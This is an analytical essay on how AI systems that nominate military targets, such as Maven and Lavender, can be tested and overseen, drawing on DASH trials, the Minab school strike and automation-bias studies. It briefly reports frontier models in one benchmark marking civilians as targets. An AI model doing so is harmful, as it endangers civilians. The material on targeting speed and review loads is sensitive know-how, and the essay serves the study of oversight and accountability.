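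The only check that used different information came from outside the process. An officer who had happened to hear of the nomination remembered a report that put the office a block away. He telephoned a colleague at the task force in Naples three days before the attack, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop it.

Someone reviewing an AI system's nominations may be no more independent than the reviewers in the Belgrade case. Wolf distinguishes two kinds of check. In a plausibility check, an operator looks at some of the system's own data and asks whether the result seems right. The other kind examines a feature the system has not used, and is more likely to reveal an error in the data. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that using AI to speed up targeting encourages people to rely on unverified outputs. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill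 chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula says the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction means little in practice if reviewers approve whatever the system proposes.

### The legal duty to verify

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own manual describes an obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Attackers must also take precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

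"Feasible" usually means practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this as comparing the civilians a precaution would save with its military disadvantages, such as delay. He argues that the duty applies at every stage of using an AI system, from deciding which groups are lawful targets and choosing the proxies to classifying each person and finding them. Careful work at one stage can't make up for carelessness at another. For example, verification fails if lawyers correctly decide that a factory is a military objective but pilots fly too high to distinguish it from civilian factories.

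Wolf considers measuring the error rate the first possible precaution when a system relies on a combination of proxies. A commander can then estimate what further precautions would achieve. Halving the error rate would prevent 100 wrong nominations in every 1,000 if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. A delay that would clearly be worthwhile in the first case might not be in the second. A very high error rate could make the method unlawful altogether if human reviewers don't correct the errors.

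But the rate alone doesn't fulfil the duty, because commanders have to verify the particular target. If the system is right 99% of the time but an analyst sees workers unloading flour from the truck, the average doesn't justify ignoring what she saw. If a drone overhead could check the cargo in a minute at no risk, the commander would probably have to use it, however good the system's record. The rate at which the system correctly identifies valid military objectives also doesn't show how many civilians are nearby or whether another weapon would spare them.

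An unknown error rate is also a legal problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that forces can't comply with the law if they field a system whose behaviour they don't sufficiently understand. It adds that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. A commander who has ten seconds for each nomination can do little to verify it, although the law considers why the time is so short. Ten seconds may be all the time available when a missile launcher is about to fire, but there is more time to check a truck that has been parked outside a warehouse since morning.

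### People also nominate without ground truth

Officers have always nominated targets without a set of correct answers to check against, but armed forces train them and judge their work anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide*, for example, has a section on each phase of the targeting cycle. People also miss a great deal of information. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East and supports using AI to help select targets, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

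The comparison with people is a good reply to the objection about ground truth. An instructor can judge whether a student checked the sources, considered other explanations and stated how sure he was, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Experts who disagree about a dual-use fuel depot may still agree that it is wrong to nominate a marked hospital based on one old report. Testers could assess some of a system's work in the same way.

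The reply is only partly convincing about changing orders and unequal harm. An officer can read a new order and apply it the same day, and can take extra care near a school. A language model can also read the order, but an army would need evidence that the model applies it correctly.

Human nominators also struggle with hidden conditions, one-sided feedback and enemies who adapt, so the comparison offers little help with these problems. As happened in Belgrade, a series of human checks can also share one error. Training does not give officers a known error rate that could be used to set an ODD. Commanders trust officers partly because they can question them and hold them responsible.

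If someone at one of the three CIA meetings had asked how the officer located the procurement office, he could have described his method, and a colleague might have realised that it was unsuitable for locating a bombing target. Wolf thinks an operator probably couldn't retrace how a system combined many proxies, especially in the time available during operations. Reviewers would then have to rely more on the system's results, which are hard to score without ground truth.

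## What do trials and recent wars show about AI in target nomination?

AI has made several stages of targeting much faster, but there is little public evidence on whether the targets it helps nominate are the right ones. Most published figures count plans or targets, or measure how long staff took to produce them.

### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run controlled experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second round, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In a two-week sprint, the developers watched crews work and built software to help the crews match aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

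In an experiment described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people working without AI produced three detailed plans of attack in about 16 minutes. The AI software produced ten in about eight seconds, a 400-fold difference in speed by the article's calculation. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

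Such a plan has the same fault as using the vehicle detector on snow, because it would use the weapon outside its limits. Noticing the fault also takes an expert, and the checking uses up some of the time saved. If checking took a minute per plan, a crew would have ten checked plans after about ten minutes. That is roughly five times the human rate, which is useful but far below 400 times.

| Round | Speed | Validity |
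|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | planning seven times as fast with AI | no more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | ten plans in 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | some AI plans not fully viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% of the best AI plans viable, against 48% of people's |

The general blamed the errors in DASH-2 on the short development time and expected later tools to make fewer. The results of the third round, which the Air Force summarized itself, support him. The summary's comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it should, because it compares the best AI results with those of the human crews in general. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points unless the judges scored very few plans.

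DASH measured planning speed and, to some extent, plan quality, but not the quality of nominations. The organisers gave the DASH-2 crews their targets, so the crews' task belonged to the third phase of the targeting cycle, in which staff match weapons to targets. A plan could get full marks for choosing the right missile for a building even if the building should not have been attacked. Models in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) often marked civilians as targets, but the test did not measure real targeting accuracy.

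### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. In 2024, Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, used a version that drew on 179 data sources. CSIS reports that the number has grown significantly since. The sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, staff had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley.

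Image models search video and satellite pictures and mark possible targets. Language models answer analysts' questions, help them interpret what an enemy intends, look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image models.

Performance maps for the image models would cover only a small part of this system. If each of the 179 sources could be current or out of date, there would be 2¹⁷⁹ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁵³.

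The best-known measure of Maven's benefits comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history. The comparison covers output and speed for a given number of staff, but not the share of targets that either cell got wrong. An exercise is a good place to measure that share because the organisers can know what every object is.

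The gain in speed may not have reduced accuracy. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose an analyst took 100 minutes over each target, and software then did all the collecting. In the same time, the analyst could handle 33 targets and still give each one three minutes of analysis, or handle two and give each one 50 minutes. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, and on Cukor's figures this is possible. Whether it happens depends on how commanders use the time saved, which can't be determined from the number of targets alone.

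### 13,000 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

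The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book for a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) indicates that developers are aiming for still greater speed.

All these figures measure speed or quantity. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but staff had identified some of them years before the war, so this isn't how long anyone spent on each nomination. If 1% of the nominations were wrong, US forces would have struck ten wrong targets on the first day. The real error rate could be much lower or much higher.

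The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Such reports can reveal individual mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because a strike on a valid target can also destroy a civilian building next door.

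### Differing accounts of Claude's role

The language model in Maven during the Iran campaign was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Published accounts differ on what it did:

- Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder, also relying on earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested them.
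- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
- Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets.
- A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that it helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports, and that people decide what to strike.

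Some of the disagreement may be about wording. A point of interest can become a target once staff develop and validate it, so one reporter might call finding it "generating a target" and another might not. But Defense One reports that Claude makes no direct recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it suggested and ranked a thousand targets.

Officials have not settled the matter. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed that his forces use advanced AI to process data and said that people make the final targeting decisions (The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*). His statement is consistent with all four accounts. Amnesty International USA, a campaign group critical of the strikes, reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how US forces had used the company's software to select targets.

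Testers need to know which account is right, because each role calls for a different test. If Claude summarises reports, they can compare its summaries with the originals. If it coordinates other models, they can check that it passes on their results unchanged. If it proposes and ranks targets, they face the problems with ground truth and hidden conditions that make nominations hard to score. None of the accounts includes an error rate for any of these roles.

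Any test results for Claude might also soon be of little use, since a different model in Maven would need new tests. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon moved to exclude Claude from its contractors' products, and in May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

### The strike on the Minab school

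On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is still no final count.

Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, but US records still listed it as military.

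The change was visible in a 2018 satellite image, which shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

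Most of what is known about AI's part comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg. By their account, as Torpey relates it, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials listed overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery among the failures. Some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. There is no public evidence that anyone had tested whether it could.

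Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Unless reviewers compared new satellite pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military, and it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison. The two explanations are compatible, because people left a wrong record in the database and some of those who might have caught it seem to have assumed that the software would catch it.

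Other safeguards had also weakened. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade resulted from a similar mistake made without AI, so the Minab strike might have happened without Maven too. But Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

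After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. To judge how well the features work, testers would also need to know how many wrong records they miss and how many valid targets they flag.

The UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. In a passage that Torpey quotes, they also found that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a lawful target. The US State Department said it gave no credibility to the report, which is not legally binding.

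The public still does not know whether a model helped propose the site or only ranked an entry that staff had supplied, whether Claude processed any of the information, or what the people who approved the strike saw. In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven's role and whether a person had verified the target if Maven had identified it. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued.

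Central Command had the investigators' findings by April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

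Minab shows that a wrong record can pass through a fast process without anyone stopping it, but one nomination isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Torpey also mentions a US special operations analyst who used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. The error was about the cargo, as with the truck that might be carrying shells or flour, and cargo is much harder to check than the type of vessel.

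### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the US House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir.

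Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Minab case makes this concern plausible, since people were involved throughout and the school was still on the target list. But measuring how speed affects the quality of human review would take an experiment. Researchers could put known errors into a list of targets and compare how many errors reviewers catch when they have ten minutes per target and when they have one.

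### Civilian harm after Maven's introduction

Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has made a rare attempt to look at the results of AI targeting instead of its speed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US strikes in Somalia, where special forces began using Maven's image models in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that the models reduced harm to civilians, and reports that the harm increased after their introduction.

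This comes closer to measuring quality, but it can't show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the models. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have led to more civilian deaths with or without AI. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules.

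Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as a target.

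### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed claims about AI in target nomination concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender reportedly lists people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel had produced 100 in a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, but it measures only the number of targets.

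The Israeli military has described the Gospel's aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high score on that measure would mean the software's recommendations matched analysts' identifications, including any that were wrong.

Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They told him that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas or another armed group. The army then approved the list for wide use. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

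This procedure resembles the ODD method because staff took a sample, scored it and decided that the error rate was acceptable. It is also the only attempt here to measure the quality of nominations directly. If the sample had 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people with no such link.

The check covered only one of the judgements a nomination requires. It did not assess whether each person was a lawful target or who else would be in the house when the bomb fell. The answers used for comparison came from other intelligence, which could share errors with the system's data. Staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked, so the result measures precision and doesn't show how many militants the system missed. The errors the officers described included marking police and civil defence workers whose communications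 resembled those of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Such errors could become more common if the army lowered the score needed to put a person on the list, so a result for one threshold would not apply to another.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

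The 90% means something different in each version. If analysts investigated every name thoroughly, it describes the list before their review, and the error rate among the people attacked could have been much lower. If they spent 20 seconds confirming that the person was a man, nearly all the errors would have remained. Neither the officers nor the military has published an error rate for the names that passed review.

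## Could target nomination be bounded by testing in another way?

Testers can evaluate parts of a nomination system's work, limit what it may propose, and measure how well people catch its mistakes, even though they can't map its errors as they can a vehicle detector's. Six proposals take one or more of these approaches, and an army could use several proposals together.

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Armed forces still use models that have not been adequately validated, mainly to structure decisions and challenge assumptions.

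### Testing the parts and leaving the judgement to people

An army could divide each nomination into questions and let software answer only those with checkable answers. For the truck outside the warehouse, software could label the vehicle, find its position on a map, report the age of each picture and search the no-strike list. Each of these tasks would have its own ODD and its own error rate in each condition. Officers would still judge what the truck is used for, whether attacking it is lawful and whether the attack would serve the commander's aim.

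Much of the work can be checked. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes US air planners working from separate copies of target lists, so someone with an old copy may not know that a site has moved to the no-strike list. A single shared system would prevent that mistake. The paper also proposes automating the scheduling of aircraft, which resembles parcel delivery, but leaving the choice of weapons and the planning of each mission to experienced people.

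The weakness of this proposal is that the software's work affects how people do theirs. An officer who receives a ranked list of 50 trucks will judge those 50 and probably not look for others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may also check less themselves if they believe the system has already compared all the sources. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that testers therefore have to evaluate the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work together. A model that scores well when tested alone may be of little use to someone who has seconds to act on its output.

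### 667 hours of review a day

Leaving the judgement to people also takes a lot of their time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations a day, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, and two people review each one. At 20 minutes per review, reviewing a day's nominations takes 1,000 × 2 × 20 = 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours.

| Time per review | Hours of review a day | Eight-hour shifts |
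|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 667 | 83 |
| 5 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 20 seconds | 11 | 1.4 |

A cell of 20 people, like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, would have less than five minutes for each review even if it did nothing else all day. The bottom row uses the time Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of such brief checks are likely wrong.

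A small cell would struggle to staff 83 shifts a day, but a large armed force could manage it. One such force put more than 2,000 people into the equivalent cell in 2003. The load would fall to about 29 shifts at the Iran campaign's average pace of 342 strikes a day, and staff can review long-known sites before a war starts. So an army that reviews each nomination for only a few seconds has usually chosen to. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't use a lack of time to excuse skipping precautions if it caused that lack by choosing an AI-enabled method.

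Software could shorten the reviews too. According to the Department of Defense, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. The same reduction would cut a 20-minute review to 36 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that it doesn't measure accuracy.

### Restricting nominations by rule

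A commander can limit what a system may propose without knowing how accurate it is. For example, the rules might be:

- **Target type:** only artillery and rocket launchers
- **Area:** only a marked zone that contains no towns
- **Age of data:** at least one picture from the past 24 hours
- **Sources:** at least two that did not draw on each other

Software would check each nomination against these rules before an officer saw it, much as a runtime monitor checks altitude or position.

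Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use such a system, and be able to withdraw it when conditions change. Their precedent is the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, which defends ships at short range. It can fire on its own, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The rules could also limit who uses a system. A senior commander who hasn't followed the reports may miss an omission in a language model's summary that a trained intelligence officer might notice.

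Probasco and colleagues also trust predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a missile will land, more than predictions of human behaviour. A rule based on this distinction might let a system nominate a gun it had located by tracking its shells, but not a person it expected to join an attack.

Testers would measure how often the software broke the rules, how many valid targets the rules excluded, and how many of the remaining nominations were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the rules remove 400 nominations, including 35 of the wrong ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the rules also exclude 365 valid targets.

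A limit on the age of data might have stopped the nomination of the school in Minab, but only if the software used the date when someone last examined the site. The date when someone last edited the database entry could be much more recent. In the Belgrade case, reviewers treated a database as a second source, although its information came from the same analyst. To apply a rule requiring independent sources, software would need to track where each record originally came from.

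A nomination could satisfy all four rules and still be wrong, for example if the target is a rocket launcher that allied troops captured that morning. The rules limit where and how often the system can make a serious mistake, but testers still need another way to find the error rate within those limits.

### Replaying past cases before panels

Testers could score nominations by replaying old cases. They give the system and several panels of experienced officers, analysts and lawyers the same file on a past candidate, containing only the intelligence that was available at the time. Each panel decides whether it would nominate the target. The panels must not know the outcome, because people who know that a strike killed children will tend to judge the evidence for it more harshly.

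The panels' answers replace ground truth, so testers have to report how often the panels agree with one another. Suppose each case has a right answer, each panel finds it with probability *q*, and the panels' mistakes are independent. Two panels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If the two panels agree on 82% of cases, *q* is 90%. A system that was always right would score only 90% against either panel, because the panel is wrong in the other 10% of cases. A system that was right 95% of the time would score 86%. Unless testers know how often panels agree, they might mistake these scores for poor performance.

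Agreement can also be high by chance. Two panels that each approve nine files in ten at random, without reading them, will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Testers can correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *E* is the agreement expected by chance. If both panels approve half the cases, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64. For the panels that approve nine in ten at random, it gives zero.

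There seem to be no public figures on how often targeting panels agree. If an army collected these figures by type of case, it could use them to define the system's domain. For example, panels might agree on 97% of cases involving rocket launchers in open country but only 70% of those involving fuel depots that also serve civilians. The army could then consider letting the system nominate launchers and leaving depots to people, since a test score for depots would mean little when panels disagree so often about them.

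The main limit of this method is that panels can agree and still be wrong. Every panel given the Belgrade file might have approved the embassy as a target, because the file put the procurement office at the wrong address. Testers therefore need a separate check of the facts in each case, which is possible only where investigators later established what was there. They also need cases where staff rightly rejected a target, which are rare in a collection of past strikes. A language model may have been trained on news reports about a famous mistake, so testers should use unpublished cases or change the names and places.

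### Running the system in the shadow of human staff

An army can run the system on current intelligence instead of old cases, without acting on what it proposes. Staff nominate targets as usual and don't see the system's output, which goes into a sealed log. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) call these unused proposals "shadow" decisions in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon.

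Here are invented results for 1,000 vehicles:

| | Staff nominate | Staff do not nominate |
|---|---|---|
| System nominates | 60 | 40 |
| System does not nominate | 20 | 880 |

Testers can investigate the 60 disagreements to find out whether the staff or the system was right. The 40 vehicles that only the system nominated are especially useful, because strike records don't include targets that staff missed. The test also exposes the system to real weather, bad data and enemy deception, which are difficult to simulate.

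But the staff can also be wrong. If they and the system rely on the same outdated record, they will make the same mistake, and investigating only the disagreements won't reveal it. Testers also need to investigate a random sample of the 940 agreements.

Porter and colleagues argue that the system has to record its own inputs and decisions, because a person's notes leave out details that can change a model's output, even when two situations look the same to an observer. The recordings also need protection, since an enemy might read them to learn how the system works or alter them to corrupt its later training or testing.

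A shadow trial can't show what happens once people start using the nominations. Staff might accept them too readily or ignore them, and the enemy might change its habits in response.

### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Testers can measure it in an exercise by planting known errors among a system's nominations, such as a school listed under its former military use, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar method for banks.

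In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a simpler task. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify a picture of an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and taken the same test in 2022.

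In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the analysis seems to include nearly all the trials with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The researchers describe the trials as ones in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice,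 would produce only about 524 trials in total, and the analysis includes 516.

The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but they could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Target nomination is more like this task than the cadets' task, because a reviewer often can't tell from the file whether a truck is carrying shells.

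What people are told about a system's testing also affects how they use it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. This is sensible if the tests covered the conditions at hand, but otherwise a reviewer who has heard that the system passed its tests may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

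A more accurate system can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose 10% of a system's nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all nominations are errors that get through. If an update halves the system's error rate but reviewers become less watchful and catch only 50% of the errors, that share rises to 2.5%. Testing the model alone could not reveal this increase.

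People can also trust a system too little. DARPA developed a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. So exercises should also count the good nominations that reviewers reject.

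The main difficulty with planted errors is making the test realistic without taking too much of the reviewers' time. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors, testers would have to plant about 300, and the reviewers would have to catch them all. If one nomination in 100 contained an error, that would take 30,000 nominations. With two 20-minute reviews of each, the test would take 20,000 hours, or 2,500 shifts. Planting an error in every tenth nomination would reduce this to 250 shifts, but reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they would in service. It is more feasible to show that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of errors, which takes about 30 planted errors, or 25 shifts at one error in ten nominations.

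### Fielding in stages

Porter and colleagues recommend fielding systems in stages when they are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They base this on how doctors are trained. A new resident starts with low-risk tasks under supervision, and the supervisor asks what they would do in harder cases. As the resident's answers and work prove sound, the hospital allows riskier tasks and reduces supervision.

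Developers would likewise train a military system for all its tasks, but the army would approve it only for the least risky task that is useful. While performing that task, the system would record what it would have done in riskier ones. Porter and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed fighter approved only for reconnaissance. If its recorded decisions are good enough, the army might next let it attack equipment electronically, with a person approving each attack. Developers can stop the software from learning during these stages, so that the evidence from each stage applies to the version used in the next.

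For a nomination system, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the system may do | What it records in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag old or contradictory records on sites already listed | sites it would send a drone to examine |
| 2 | propose sites for a drone to examine | sites it would nominate for attack |
| 3 | nominate launchers in open country, with two reviewers | nominations near towns |
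| 4 | nominate more types of target, or work with one reviewer | nominations in areas still excluded |

The army should decide before each stage how much evidence it needs to move on. If investigators check 300 independent shadow nominations and find no serious errors, that would support an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of serious errors. The army may then be justified in moving from stage 2 to stage 3 for the types of target it tested, but not for others.

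Updates can make this evidence out of date. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates to arrive within "hours and days" and suggests that specially qualified people test them in the units. If each of those 300 checks took 40 minutes, repeating them all would take 25 eight-hour shifts per update. A unit that received daily updates could probably rerun only a small set of important cases.

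The comparison with doctors is also flawed because a supervisor usually learns how the patient fared, while an army may never learn what was in the truck. Human Rights Watch raises the more basic objection that developers should establish how a system behaves before it is used, rather than refine it on the battlefield against real people. It adds that withdrawing a faulty system afterwards is not a sufficient safeguard, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. This objection is strong against stages 3 and 4, where a wrong nomination can lead to a death, but much weaker against stage 1, where a false flag only wastes some of an analyst's time.

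The Maven Smart System has spread differently. Its 2024 contract initially covered five US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. By early 2026 all 11 had licences. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. In his memo he promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. But the Pentagon has not published error rates that would explain why it widened Maven's use when it did. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior review at each step either, because it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

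### Whether AI should nominate targets at all

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Probasco and colleagues also call people the last line of defence, but they want armed forces to train and examine operators, certify each unit repeatedly and record every incident. Their version is more convincing because some people catch far more errors than others. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, so armed forces can't rely on a person to catch errors until someone has measured how many that person catches.

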